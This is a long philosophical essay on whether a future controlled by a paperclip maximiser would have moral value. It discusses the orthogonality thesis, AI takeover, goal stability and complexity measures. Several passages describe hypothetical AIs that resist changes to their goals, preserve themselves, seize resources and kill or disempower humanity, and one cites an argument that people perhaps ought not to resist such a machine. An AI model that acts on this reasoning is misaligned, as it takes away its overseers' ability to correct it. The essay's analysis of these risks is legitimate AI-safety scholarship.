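# The moral value of futures shaped by non-human optimisers with simple goals

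## The question and the ideas it rests on

The paperclip maximiser is an imagined artificial agent whose only aim is to make as many paperclips as possible. Philosophers and AI researchers mostly use it to explain why a highly capable machine might be dangerous. It also raises the ethical question of whether a long-term future controlled by such an agent would be worth anything, and whether it could be worth nearly as much as one steered by human values. The answer depends on what that future would contain besides paperclips, and on what makes any future good.

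The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the example of a paperclip-making machine twice in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He first used it to argue that a superintelligence (an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human minds in practically every field) could have a completely arbitrary sole goal, such as making paperclips, and would resist any attempt to change it. Later in the paper, he used it to describe an accident. A well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing the machine's goal system, and the machine turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

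Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had mentioned AIs devoted to making paperclips on a mailing list a few months before Bostrom presented his paper, and it is unclear who thought of the idea first. Editors of the wiki at LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, have credited both men. An older entry, LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizers* (2009), names Bostrom, and the later *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)* names Yudkowsky. According to the later entry, Yudkowsky had in mind a machine whose builders give it some other goal, but whose internal processes settle on one that looks random to humans, such as a tiny molecular squiggle. The problem in his version is therefore not a badly chosen instruction. This difference matters a good deal to engineers but little here, because a universe of paperclips is worth the same however the machine got its goal.

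Yudkowsky's *Paperclip maximizer* gives a more exact definition. The agent scores a whole history of the universe as U = t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + …, where each t is the number of seconds that one paperclip lasts. It always takes the action that it expects to give the highest U. A human life changes the score only through its effect on paperclips.

The paperclips are a placeholder for any simple goal. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) lists two others alongside them, counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and calculating the decimal places of pi for ever. The LessWrong wiki adds an agent whose goal is to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics, and which converts all the matter it can reach into computers to do so.

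### Terms

An *optimiser* is a process that steers the world towards states that rank high on some objective, as a chess program steers the board towards won positions. Yudkowsky's essay *Measuring Optimization Power* measures the strength of this steering by the fraction of possible outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the process achieved. A process that lands among the best thousand of a billion outcomes has reached the top millionth. An optimiser need not have a mind. Biological evolution is one, although it has no central controller and nobody wrote down its objective, and the online introduction to optimisation *Draft* uses it as an example.

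A *simple goal* is an objective that a short description specifies in full, such as "maximise the number of paperclips". "Be kind to people" is also short, but it isn't simple in this sense because most of its content depends on what the listener already knows about kindness. A simple goal can still be very hard to achieve. Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* gives as one example the goal of making a certain cryptographic function of the universe's quantum state come out as zero as often as possible, which takes one line to state but which nobody would know how to begin pursuing.

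A *terminal goal* is what an agent pursues for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is what it pursues only because it helps achieve another goal. For the paperclip maximiser, making paperclips is terminal and physics research is instrumental. Bostrom argued in 2012 that some instrumental goals, such as staying in existence, keeping one's present goals and acquiring resources, serve almost any terminal goal. Even an agent whose goal was exactly 32 paperclips might go on gathering resources to keep checking that it had made 32, if it gave up nothing by doing so. And once a machine can build probes that copy themselves, it needs little more than one launch to reach a large part of the observable universe. So the thought experiment is about the *optimiser's future*, the long-term future that results when an optimiser with a simple goal controls the available resources. Its counterpart is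 a *human-shaped future*, one steered by human values or what they develop into, whatever beings live in it.

*Final value* is the value something has for its own sake. Money is valuable for what it buys, while most people think an hour of enjoyment is worth something even if nothing comes of it. Final value in the moral sense concerns what is good, regardless of who wants it, whereas a terminal goal is a fact about an agent. That the maximiser pursues paperclips for their own sake therefore does not show that paperclips have final value. The two ideas are easy to confuse, and Bostrom's usage encourages this, since he writes of agents "placing final value" on whatever they pursue for its own sake.

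Perhaps the maximiser's satisfaction has some moral value. In that case the maximiser would have to be a *moral patient*, a being whose interests count morally in their own right. Most views include dogs in this category, and none include paperclips. Philosophers disagree about machines. Some require conscious experience, and others think desires and preferences could be enough. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky treat the moral status of machines as a separate question from the harm machines might do, and a machine can be dangerous whether or not its interests count.

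### The orthogonality thesis

The question arises only if an agent can be extremely capable and still care about nothing except paperclips. Bostrom called this assumption the orthogonality thesis. In his 2012 wording, intelligence and final (terminal) goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", so almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He allows a few exceptions. A very unintelligent system may be unable to hold very complex motives, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

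Yudkowsky supports the thesis by imagining aliens who pay a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many. An agent that simply wants paperclips could reason at least as well, because working out which policies lead to paperclips is the same task whether the agent wants the payment or the paperclips. More thought would not lead this agent to change its goal either. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because it would lead to more killing, which his current values oppose. The agent would likewise judge by its current goal and refuse to rewrite itself into something that makes fewer paperclips.

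Some critics reply that a superintelligence would reason better than humans about everything, including ethics, and would therefore see that making paperclips is not worthwhile. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung grants that it would reason better, but says it might write excellent ethics papers and still have no motive to act on them.

Olle Häggström's objection, which Dung also discusses, is that a superintelligence might have a motive to act morally. Suppose that there are objective moral truths, that a superintelligence would know them, and that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right has some motivation to do it. Then the superintelligence has some motivation to act rightly. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards the first premise, moral realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned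 towards the third, moral internalism. Dung answers that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. If a machine announces that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, the internalist concludes that the announcement was not a sincere moral judgement, but the machine could still act this way. Dung's answer seems right, so the objection does not refute the thesis as a claim about what is possible.

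The thesis is less well supported as a guide to what people will actually build. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the separation of intelligence from values, arguing that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. That argument concerns evolved minds, and it is not obvious how far it applies to trained ones. Dung notes that engineers can train a system to excel at almost any reward they specify, including game-playing systems that circle endlessly to collect points, but he leaves open whether training on just any reward could produce the wide-ranging abilities of a superintelligence. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that no known example of a trained system learning the wrong goal comes close to the error a catastrophe would require, and that any current language model can explain why it is a mistake to collect keys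 and ignore the chests. The lack of close examples is stronger evidence than the models' ability to explain the mistake, because, as Dung argues, knowing what someone meant is different from caring about it.

If the thesis were false, the consequences would depend on how it failed. If high intelligence guaranteed good goals, a highly capable paperclip maximiser could not exist, any superintelligence in control of the future would aim at what is good, and the puzzle would largely disappear. Dung accepts that such a machine might even cause human extinction, if extinction were morally good, and says that people probably ought not to resist it in that case. The thesis would also be false if every AI ended up pursuing only its own survival, a view Yudkowsky mentions in order to reject it. The same question would then apply to that simple goal instead of paperclips. If the thesis is true but such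 agents are improbable, there is less reason to worry about the futures they would create, but the question of how good those futures would be is unchanged.

Yudkowsky stresses that the orthogonality thesis describes which agents are possible. He says it is not an argument in favour of paperclips and does not imply that all moralities are equally sound. The thesis therefore does not answer whether a future shaped by such agents would have moral value.

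### The takeover and its aftermath

In most versions of the story, the optimiser kills everyone or at least takes away all their control over what happens next. This harms them, and if the optimiser is the sort of agent that can do wrong, it also wrongs them. The value of the universe afterwards is a separate question.

In one hypothetical history, an optimiser seizes the Earth from its inhabitants. In another, an asteroid has already killed everyone before an identical optimiser arrives from another star, so it harms nobody. A million years later, the two universes contain the same things arranged in the same way. This later state is equally good or bad in both, even though only one history began with a mass killing. Someone can therefore see worth in the optimiser's future without excusing the takeover, just as someone can admire a city without approving of the conquest that founded it.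 Someone who believes in rights can add that it would be impermissible to bring the takeover about, however good the future that followed.

Things essential to human flourishing could also be lost without anyone dying or even objecting. Bostrom warned in 2003 of a "false utopia", a state of affairs that people might now judge desirable but in which these things are gone for good.

Matthew Barnett, in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, shows that moral judgements about an AI takeover depend heavily on whether people focus on the takeover itself or on its aftermath. ("Unaligned" AIs are systems that do not share human preferences.) For someone who thinks the survival of the human species matters in itself, extinction is a disaster whatever comes next. Someone who cares about the people alive today will also focus mainly on what the takeover does to them. A total utilitarian, who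 ranks outcomes by the sum of wellbeing in them, will focus almost entirely on the aftermath if they also think most of that wellbeing lies in the far future. Barnett finds that, from this standpoint, unaligned AIs "don't seem clearly bad in expectation relative to their alternatives", and that the judgement then depends largely on whether they would be conscious or create conscious beings.

### Three comparisons

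Barnett's phrase "relative to their alternatives" doesn't specify the alternatives. One is a universe with no minds. Another is an ideal human-shaped future, in which human values develop well and are fulfilled. A third is the future that humans would probably make, with whatever selfishness, error and bad luck that involves.

We can score an empty universe at 0 and the ideal human-shaped future at 1, with futures that contain more bad than good falling below 0. This scale assumes that the worth of whole futures can be compared in this way, which some moral theories deny. If, purely for illustration, the optimiser's future scored 0.001, perhaps because some of the machines that run the factories enjoy their work, it would be better than an empty universe but would still lose 99.9% of the possible value. People who call such a future "worthless" and people who insist that it has some value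 may therefore agree on its score.

How it compares with the future that humans would probably make depends on a number that nobody knows:

| Probable human future | Optimiser's future | Result of getting the optimiser's future instead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | Nearly everything lost |
| 0.002 | 0.001 | Half lost, though there was little to lose |
| −0.1 | 0.001 | An improvement |

On these figures, replacing a guaranteed empty universe with a guaranteed optimiser's future gains 0.001. Adding one percentage point to the chance of the ideal future, when the alternative is an empty universe, gains 0.01, ten times as much. Someone could therefore be glad that the optimiser's future is better than an empty universe and still spend almost all their effort on making the ideal future more likely.

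Writers on the subject have not always said which comparison they mean. The title of a May 2013 LessWrong discussion, "Is a paperclipper better than nothing?", makes the comparison with an empty universe explicit. The LessWrong wiki uses the ideal future as its standard when it warns that seemingly small deviations from human values could lose most of the value of the future, a claim known as the fragility of value. Barnett compares unaligned AIs with their alternatives, which need not be ideal, and relies on cosmopolitan impartiality, the refusal to discount beings because they are unlike oneself. His conclusion and the wiki's warning could both be true, although they seem to conflict. If the future that humans would probably make is also near 0.001, an optimiser could lose nearly all the value of the ideal future and still leave a future almost as good as the one humans would have made.

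## Whether a simple goal produces a simple future

The value of the optimiser's future depends on what it contains. In *Let's make paperclips!*, Venkat Arun, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, suspects that this future would be "surprisingly rich", whereas most people who hear the story picture only heaps of identical paperclips.

1. Making as many paperclips as possible takes extraordinary quantities of steel, so the maximiser has to find better ways to extract and process ore, and eventually has to fetch it from other planets.
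2. The furnaces and spacecraft need a secure supply of energy, and improving them takes science and engineering on a vast scale.
3. Coordinating all this takes a great deal of intelligence, and keeping that intelligence creative might take some play and art.
4. If the agents doing the work run different software, whatever works best survives and spreads. Some agents would learn to cooperate, and communities might follow, with something that functions like love or friendship, and also like tribalism and hatred.
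5. Something similar has already happened on Earth. Evolution's only rule was to replicate, and out of it came consciousness, science, friendship and music.

The mining and engineering are close to certain because, as Bostrom points out, almost any ambitious goal calls for resources and better technology. The play and art are much less certain. Human scientists may need them because of the kind of animal humans are, whereas a designed mind might get its new ideas from a systematic search. The maximiser would spend resources on play only if no less demanding method led to as many clips. The communities depend on the agents being different from one another. Arun allows that they might all run identical software and cooperate almost perfectly, in which case selection would have no variation to work on. Much of the argument therefore depends on the comparison with evolution.

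### The analogy with evolution

Replication is about as simple a rule as paperclip production, and it led to humans. But natural selection works quite differently from a maximiser.

When biologists say that natural selection favours replication, they mean only that organisms which leave more descendants become more common. Nobody compares organisms with that goal and corrects those that stray, and the organisms don't pursue it either. *Non-superintelligent paperclip maximizers are normal* points out that organisms' goals have to correlate well with survival and reproduction but need not be identical with reproductive success. People want company, sex, status and good food, for example, and they still want them when they use contraception. Much of what people value seems to have come from drives that happened to serve replication without aiming at it.

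A maximiser would leave a much smaller gap than evolution does between its goal and the behaviour of its parts, because it represents the goal and can check the parts against it. Suppose two of its mining robots became friends and began to spend time together. The maximiser would keep the friendship if it raised output and redesign the robots if it lowered output. The same habit in animals might last for millions of years, as long as it didn't reduce their number of offspring too much.

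Biological replication also differs from paperclip maximising in what it multiplies. An organism is both the product of replication and the machinery that carries it out, so a world full of successful replicators is full of working machinery. Paperclips do nothing, and the robots and laboratories used to make them are only a means, so a maximiser has reason to turn their steel into clips at the end too. A maximiser without rivals can also finish its work, whereas a lineage of organisms never does, since a gazelle's speed is good enough only until the cheetahs get faster.

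Finally, Earth is a single case, and anyone who asks whether replication leads to minds must live somewhere it did. That it happened here is therefore weak evidence about how often it happens. For roughly the first three billion years of life on Earth, replication produced little besides microbes. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) argues that nobody has established the value of general intelligence for a species' survival on evolutionary timescales, although it grants that the intuitive case has strengths. Unlike early life, Arun's machines start with an intelligent maximiser, so their world doesn't have to wait for intelligence to evolve.

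Friendship and music arose where nothing was enforcing the rule. This removes most of the support that the history of life seemed to give for expecting them in the optimiser's future, though it doesn't show that this future would be barren.

### With and without a central controller

Arun sees the importance of enforcement, and he describes what would happen with it and without it.

Without a central authority, natural selection takes over. One machine puts slightly more energy into copying itself and slightly less into making paperclips. Another saves material by making smaller clips. The machines that reproduce best come to dominate, and paperclip production dwindles, though it persists for a while after it has stopped being useful to the machines. This needn't take long. If one machine in a million leaves 1% more copies per generation than the others, its descendants equal all the rest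 in number after about 1,400 generations.

Arun's analogy fits this version best, but here the optimiser has lost control. Evolution among machines shapes the future, and any richness that results is no evidence that enforcing a simple goal would produce the same. A commenter in the 2013 LessWrong discussion *Is a paperclipper better than nothing?* made much the same point by imagining a maximiser of RNA, the molecule that may have carried the first genes. The commenter thought that a perfect paperclipper would be bad, but that an imperfect one could be as useful as early life on Earth.

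Losing control doesn't guarantee a rich world either. Fish that live in dark caves tend to lose their eyes, which use energy and no longer help them. If large minds hinder copying more than they help it, free selection among the machines could likewise remove their intelligence and leave something more like mould. Another commenter in the discussion remarked that an unchanging super-bacterium that turns the whole universe into copies of itself is no different from a paperclipper. The commenter thought people usually value life because it is diverse and might evolve into something like persons, not merely because it reproduces.

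If there is a central controller, Arun expects the civilisation to resemble a single organism, whose parts serve the whole as the cells of a body do. But mistakes and mutations would still cause some parts to go rogue, as cells do when they become cancerous. The controller would eliminate many of these but perhaps not all, especially where removing them would be a greater burden than tolerating them. A small ecosystem of rogue machines could then live in and around the larger system, just elusive enough to survive. Arun compares this to the hypothesis that some viruses began as pieces of cellular genetic material that escaped and became able to replicate on their own.

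His own condition limits how large this ecosystem can get, because the controller tolerates the rogues only while they reduce its output by less than removing them would. If hunting down the last of them would use one part in a million of its output, the controller will accept losses of up to about that much, and a population that grows past this point becomes worth attacking. Rogue machines can matter much to the value of the whole future only if the controller pursues its goal badly or its goal changes.

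### Whether the goal would drift

Value drift is a gradual change in the goals that an agent or a lineage of agents pursues. Commenters in *Is a paperclipper better than nothing?* disagreed about whether a maximiser would undergo it. One imagined a maximiser spread so widely that messages take too long to arrive, so groups of its subunits must act partly on their own. Over eons, mutation would change what these subunits valued. The maximiser would resist, but resisting could compete with making clips quickly and avoiding extinction, so it might accept some drift.

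Another commenter replied that properly stored digital data doesn't mutate at random. A machine can detect damage to a file by checking its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that almost certainly changes if even one bit of the file does, and can replace any damaged copy from a backup. The goal could then change only through bad decisions, which the maximiser would work hard to avoid in order to keep its goal.

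Someone objected that the maximiser might never have studied cryptography, because making more clips looked like the better choice at the time. Every agent sometimes has to choose between developing a theory with uncertain gains and pursuing its goal directly, and it can choose wrongly. The reply was that hashes mainly guard against adversaries, and that the maximiser needs simpler forms of error correction whether or not it studies cryptography. Hard drives and DVDs reserve space for error correction, nobody can build very advanced computers without it, and the genetic code has a similar redundancy.

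An example shows how cheap this protection is. Suppose that the maximiser has a trillion colonies, that a file of a million bits specifies its goal, and that each stored bit has a one in 100 billion chance of flipping on any given day. Each colony keeps several copies of every bit and once a day resets them all to the majority value. An error survives only if most of the copies of one bit flip on the same day. Over 100 trillion years, and assuming that the flips are independent, the results are these:

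| Copies of each bit | Expected errors in one colony's file | Colonies with a corrupted goal, out of a trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | About 11 | Nearly all |
| 5 | About 0.0000000004 | About 365 |
| 7 | About 10⁻²⁰ | Almost certainly none |

A small file that would almost certainly be corrupted on its own is therefore almost certain to survive with four extra copies. Real failures are not independent, since one collision can destroy every copy in a building, but keeping copies in different places removes most of this risk. The method still needs power and working machinery for the daily check.

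*AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that artificial general intelligence would make it feasible to preserve even nuanced specifications of many different values perfectly, and to build institutions that would very probably pursue those values competently for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years. People may not do this even if it is feasible, because they may not want to or may not agree to it. These obstacles don't apply to a maximiser, which wants to preserve its goal and has no one whose agreement it needs.

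The weak point in the argument for stable goals is the assumption that a system keeps its goal separate from the rest of its thinking, so that it can learn and improve without changing the goal. Trained systems' goals might instead be mixed up with everything else they have learned. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) argues that permanent lock-in is the default, but it also warns that a system which keeps updating itself may come to reinterpret its goals. *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024) questions whether copying a precise set of human goals into a machine would work, because human goals are ambiguous and keep changing, and the result would probably be incoherent. It proposes making the sensible management of goals one of the system's motives, so that its goals stay stable or change only gradually.

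Ambiguity is less of a problem for a paperclip maximiser. It might still have to decide whether a molecule-sized or bent clip counts, but changing its answer would only fill the universe with smaller or more crooked clips, which would make the future no richer. Drift would have to go in a particular direction to improve the future, and according to the LessWrong wiki, human values are unlikely to emerge spontaneously from a generic optimisation process. On balance, the case for expecting a stable goal seems stronger, at least for a maximiser that already controlled galaxies. Hoping for drift means hoping that such an agent fails to preserve its goal, despite having the means and motive to do so, and that the resulting change happens to be a good one.

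### When experiment stops paying

Much of the activity in Arun's world is research, so it matters how long the research would last. Computer scientists describe a choice between *exploration*, trying something new to learn whether it is better, and *exploitation*, using the best method found so far. Exploration takes time and resources now, and any benefit comes later. An agent should therefore explore a great deal when it has a long future ahead and stop exploring when it is nearly finished.

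The rule for a single experiment is easy to write down. Say that it costs *c* clips, has a probability *p* of success, and if it succeeds raises all remaining production by a fraction *g*. With *R* clips still to make, the maximiser should run the experiment when

p × g × R > c.

Suppose testing a new furnace design means making a million fewer clips, and the design has a 1% chance of raising output by 0.1%. The test is worthwhile if more than 100 billion clips remain to be made. With the resources of a galaxy still untouched, this condition is easily met, and the maximiser would run experiments with far worse odds. As the raw material runs out, *R* falls towards zero, and eventually no experiment is worthwhile. The chance of success probably falls too, because the easy improvements come first.

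The maximiser values knowledge only as a means of making paperclips, so it has no reason to keep investigating once further discoveries wouldn't help it make more. Many people, however, want to know how the universe began whether or not the answer is useful, and a civilisation that values knowledge for its own sake can keep looking for answers that have no practical use.

*Paperclips can't fight back* gives a reason to think that the returns would never disappear entirely. Paperclips can do almost nothing about a threat, and a maximiser formed at roughly our present state of knowledge can't tell what threats the universe contains, whether natural events or unknown competitors. Pursuing the goal competently therefore requires flexible intelligence to guard the clips. One central mind couldn't do this, because danger may appear anywhere and signals can't travel faster than light. Our galaxy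 is about 100,000 light-years across, so a colony on one side that asked the other for instructions would wait 200,000 years for a reply. Each region would need its own minds. These would see different evidence and specialise in local conditions, since carrying every capability everywhere is wasteful, and they would become different individuals even though they shared a goal. The essay compares them to identical twins, who would answer a survey about their values the same way but have different lives and personalities.

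This is a better argument for lasting variety than Arun's, because it doesn't need the maximiser to lose control. One commenter objected that a maximiser that creates many independent minds has to make sure they all keep wanting paperclips in every unexpected circumstance. If this was difficult, it would have a reason to build fewer or stupider minds. The essay's conclusion also concedes that the share of matter given over to intelligence depends on how strongly the environment rewards a rapid response to new dangers. This pressure would probably weaken with time. A maximiser that has met no rival in ten billion years and catalogued every natural hazard in its region needs fewer and simpler guards than it did at the start. Commenters disagreed about whether the guards would enjoy their work, suffer from it or feel nothing.

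### The building phase and the static phase

The optimiser's future would therefore have a busy period and then a quiet one, and their relative lengths matter a great deal. Suppose the maximiser spends 10 billion years spreading through space and building, and the finished clips then last for 100 trillion years. The building phase takes up about 0.01% of the total, so anyone who looked at this universe at a random moment would almost certainly see clips and a few caretakers.

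If thought and cooperation are what make a future good, however, their total amount matters more than the share of time they occupy. Let one unit be the activity of all reachable matter working for one year, and suppose active machinery makes up 1% of that matter during the building phase and one part in a million afterwards.

| | Building phase | Static phase |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 10 billion years | 100 trillion years |
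| Share of matter in active machinery | 1% | 0.0001% |
| Total activity | 100 million units | 100 million units |

A tiny crew of caretakers does as much over the static phase as the whole machine civilisation did while it was building. Without caretakers, the total is halved. Either total is far larger than that of everything that has happened on Earth. But a human-shaped future that kept a tenth of its matter active for the whole period would reach about 10 trillion units, 50,000 times as much. This comparison favours the human-shaped future because it ignores limits on energy. The figures also measure only the amount of activity, which need not be valuable.

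The static phase itself depends on exactly what the goal counts. "As many paperclips as possible" can mean at least three things.

If the goal is to maximise the number of clips *ever made*, the maximiser gains nothing by keeping a clip. With enough steel for 1,000 clips and enough energy to forge 10,000, its best plan is to make a clip, melt it down and make it again until the energy is gone, which yields 10,000 clips instead of 1,000. This future has no static phase, because the factories run for as long as the energy lasts. Research stops once no further experiment would raise the total, and after that the factories repeat the same cycle, so most of this future may contain nothing new.

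If the goal is to have the largest possible number of clips *existing at one moment*, the maximiser builds towards a single peak. It converts its mines, then its laboratories, and finally as much of itself as it can. After the peak it has no preference about anything, including whether the clips last. Any remaining machinery could then change in any way, but there will be very little of it, because each machine left unconverted means fewer clips at the peak.

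Yudkowsky's formula counts *clip-years*, the total time for which all the clips last, so it gives the maximiser reasons both to build early and to maintain what it builds. In the example, setting aside a millionth of all matter for maintenance is worthwhile if it lengthens the average clip's life by more than 100 million years, which is a millionth of 100 trillion. Because almost all of the clip-years come in the long static phase, a maximiser of this kind might begin with a great deal of scientific research. Delaying all production for a century to do this research would take 100 years from each clip's 100 trillion, or one part in a trillion, so the delay is worthwhile if it raises the final number of clips by more than that. The real loss would be larger, because the expansion of the universe carries galaxies out of reach in the meantime.

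A few words in the goal therefore determine whether the future is endless repetitive industry, a single peak followed by nothing, or a preserved collection maintained by a small workforce. Arun's description fits the early period of all three futures, but the goal itself doesn't keep the invention going in any of them.

### Complex values and simple outcomes

So far the doubt has been whether simple goals lead to simple futures. Wei Dai, a regular contributor to LessWrong, raised the opposite doubt in *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* (2010). He agreed with the prevailing view there that human values are complex, in the sense that they don't compress into one simple rule or a few. But he thought that people had slipped into assuming that agents with complex values must create a complex future. Values and outcomes can each be simple or complex, which gives four combinations:

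| | Simple outcome | Complex outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple values** | A universe of paperclips after the building phase | The machine civilisation that Arun describes |
| **Complex values** | A universe that Dai's alien fills with orgasmium | A human-shaped future that keeps the variety people care about |

Dai imagines an alien who has all the values of a typical human and one more. He wants to fill the universe with orgasmium (also called hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible), and he values this orders of magnitude more than all his other goals. As long as he can't do it, he has friends and hobbies and is largely indistinguishable from anyone else. But if he passes his values on to a superintelligent AI, the universe ends up rather simple, even though his values are no less complex than a human's.

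People may be more like this alien than they realise. Dai observed that most human values don't seem to scale very well with resources. A person can use only so much food or living space, and the same may be true of friendship. With a galaxy's resources, people might easily satisfy nearly all their desires, and the few that could absorb the remaining resources would then largely shape the future.

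Suppose, using invented numbers, that a person has two values. Friendship is worth 1 point per unit of resources but is fully satisfied after 100 units. Pleasure is worth only 0.001 points per unit but has no upper limit. If the person has 100 units, they all go to friendship, and nobody would guess that pleasure mattered. If the person has a billion units, 100 still go to friendship and the rest go to pleasure, for a total of about 1,000,100 points. An AI that cared only about pleasure would lose the 100 points from friendship, or about 0.01% of the value. Dai suggested that if only a few human values scale, a superintelligence with just those values might achieve almost everything people want. Its builders might be able to specify those values by hand, which would avoid the dangers of trying to extract all human values automatically. He wasn't sure that this was the right approach. It would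 depend on whether leaving values out loses less than the mistakes in extracting them would.

The suggestion fails if the values combine in a different way, as Dai said. The example adds the two scores. If they multiply instead, a future with unlimited pleasure and no friendship scores a million times zero, which is zero. The best plan still spends 100 units on friendship and the rest of the billion on pleasure, so the two universes would use all but 0.00001% of their matter in the same way, yet the one without friendship would be worth nothing. How much of a universe looks simple is therefore a poor guide to how much value it has lost. A commenter under Dai's post went further and denied that human values can be cleanly separated and then added or multiplied, because some of them are about how the others should fit together.

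Which values scale is another open question. One commenter's list included safety, power, having as many descendants as possible, living forever, compassion and exploration. Some of these would fill the universe with much the same thing, but exploration wouldn't, nor would compassion if it were directed at many different kinds of creature. Dai added that a future shaped by a few scalable values need not be mostly simple, since simple values don't always lead to simple outcomes.

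Another commenter went further, arguing that even orgasmium would require interstellar travel, the farming of stars and the conquest of any civilisations in the way, none of which sounds simple. Whether it counts as simple depends partly on how one measures complexity. But an agent who wanted only orgasmium would press a button that filled the universe with stable orgasmium without any starships or engineering, and would regret nothing. A maximiser offered a similar button for paperclips would likewise skip the whole of Arun's civilisation.

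## Complexity and order as sources of value

If complexity or order is good for its own sake, a paperclip maximiser's future has some final value even if nothing in it ever feels anything. The universe would hold a great deal of machinery before it filled up with clips, and even the finished clips would be more orderly than the rock they came from. But "complexity" and "order" cover several quantities, and something high in one is often low in another. A perfect crystal, for example, is about as orderly as matter can be but hardly complex.

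### Four measures

*Entropy* is the usual measure of disorder. To find the entropy of a gas, a physicist picks a coarse description, such as its temperature and pressure, and counts the detailed arrangements of molecules that fit it. The entropy is S = k log W, where W is that count and k is a constant. A sandcastle has lower entropy than a flat beach because far fewer arrangements of the grains make a castle. In information theory, entropy is the average number of bits needed to record the outcome of a random process, which is one bit for a fair coin and none for a coin that always lands heads.

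*Kolmogorov complexity* is the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. A very short program can print a picture made of a million white pixels. If a coin toss decides whether each pixel is black or white, the picture almost certainly has no pattern to exploit, so the program has to list every pixel. Fewer than one such picture in 500,000 has a program even 20 bits shorter than the picture itself. Changing the programming language changes the length by at most a fixed amount, because the program can begin with a translator. No procedure can calculate this length for every object, but any file compressor gives an upper limit.

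*Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette, 2014) points out that both quantities are highest for random objects. A measure of complexity in the ordinary sense should be low for random objects as well as simple ones.

The IBM researcher Charles Bennett proposed *logical depth*, which measures a program's running time instead of its length. It is roughly the number of steps that the shortest program for an object takes to run. Bennett (1994), in *Complexity in the Universe*, defines this precisely by imagining a computer that runs programs typed at random. An object is *t* steps deep, with *b* bits of confidence, if runs of *t* steps or fewer contribute less than 1/2ᵇ of the total probability that the computer outputs it. Short programs are more likely to be typed by chance, so they contribute most of the total.

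The all-white picture and the coin-toss picture are both shallow, since a computer can print the first with a simple loop and the second by copying out a list. The second million digits of pi look random, but a short program can produce them if it runs for long enough. They may be deep, although nobody has ruled out a short program that produces them quickly. Bennett's example from nature is a fossil, which is plausible only as the product of a long evolution. Under what he calls a slow growth law, a fast process almost never turns a shallow object into a deep one.

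The physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd instead separate an object's regularities from its accidental features, and define its *effective complexity* as the length of a highly compressed description of the regularities alone. *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth* (Ay, Müller and Szkoła, 2008) gives a formal version. In it, a theory of an object is a probability distribution *E* over possible objects, with a length, K(E), and an entropy, H(E), which measures how much the theory leaves to chance. A good theory makes the object a typical outcome and keeps the sum K(E) + H(E) close to the object's Kolmogorov complexity. The effective complexity is the length of the shortest good theory.

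Suppose the left half of the picture is coin-toss noise and the right half is its mirror image. The Kolmogorov complexity is about 500,000 bits, because a program has to list one half and then reflect it. The best theory is "any picture with mirror symmetry". If this takes 100 bits to state, the effective complexity is about 100 bits, and the remaining 500,000 or so bits are accidental. Ay and his co-authors prove that fully random strings are always simple by this measure.

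Someone has to decide which features of an object count as accidental. A shopkeeper ignores the scratches on a coin, while a detective may care only about them. *Measuring complexity* (2019) reports that Gell-Mann and Lloyd themselves called their measure subjective for this reason.

### How a universe of paperclips scores

Suppose the blueprint for one clip takes 10,000 bits. A program that describes many identical clips in regular rows must contain the blueprint, the number of clips, and a short loop that puts each clip in the next place. Writing down any number up to 10⁵⁰ takes about 166 bits, since log₂(10⁵⁰) ≈ 166, and doubling the number adds one bit. Leaving aside the loop, about 10,166 bits therefore describe up to 10⁵⁰ clips. At a gram each, that many clips would have the mass of 50 million billion suns, but their description would fit into 1,271 characters of plain text, which is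 less than a page.

Real clips would differ slightly. If each clip had random scratches that took 100 bits to describe, an exact description of all the clips would need about 10⁵² bits. The scratches would enormously increase the Kolmogorov complexity but barely change the effective complexity.

| | Entropy | Kolmogorov complexity | Logical depth | Effective complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect crystal | Very low | Very low | Low | Very low |
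| Random noise | Highest possible | Highest possible | Low | Very low |
| Universe of identical clips | Low for its size | About 10,166 bits | About that of one clip | At most about that of one clip's blueprint |
| Living planet | Intermediate | High | High | High, with a limit on computing time |

The universe of clips has roughly the depth of one clip because copying is easy. Bennett observes that one bacterium seems much more complex than none, but only slightly less complex than the bottleful of descendants it soon produces. A universe filled with exact copies of the Earth would have about the depth of one Earth. Age alone doesn't make something deep either. Old rocks contain evidence of how long ago they solidified, but a computer could quickly simulate their uneventful history. A stock of clips that sat unchanged for 100 trillion years would gain almost no depth.

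A living planet differs from a universe of clips because much has happened to it and much of the evidence survives. *The Science of Murray Gell-Mann* (2019) describes complex things as those that take both regular processes and many historical accidents to produce. Genomes are full of such accidents, points where evolution could as easily have gone another way. Bennett estimates that the parts of a higher organism share roughly a hundred million bits of information, largely because each cell carries the same genome. Two cells of one animal would then share about 10,000 times as many bits as it takes to describe the whole universe of clips.

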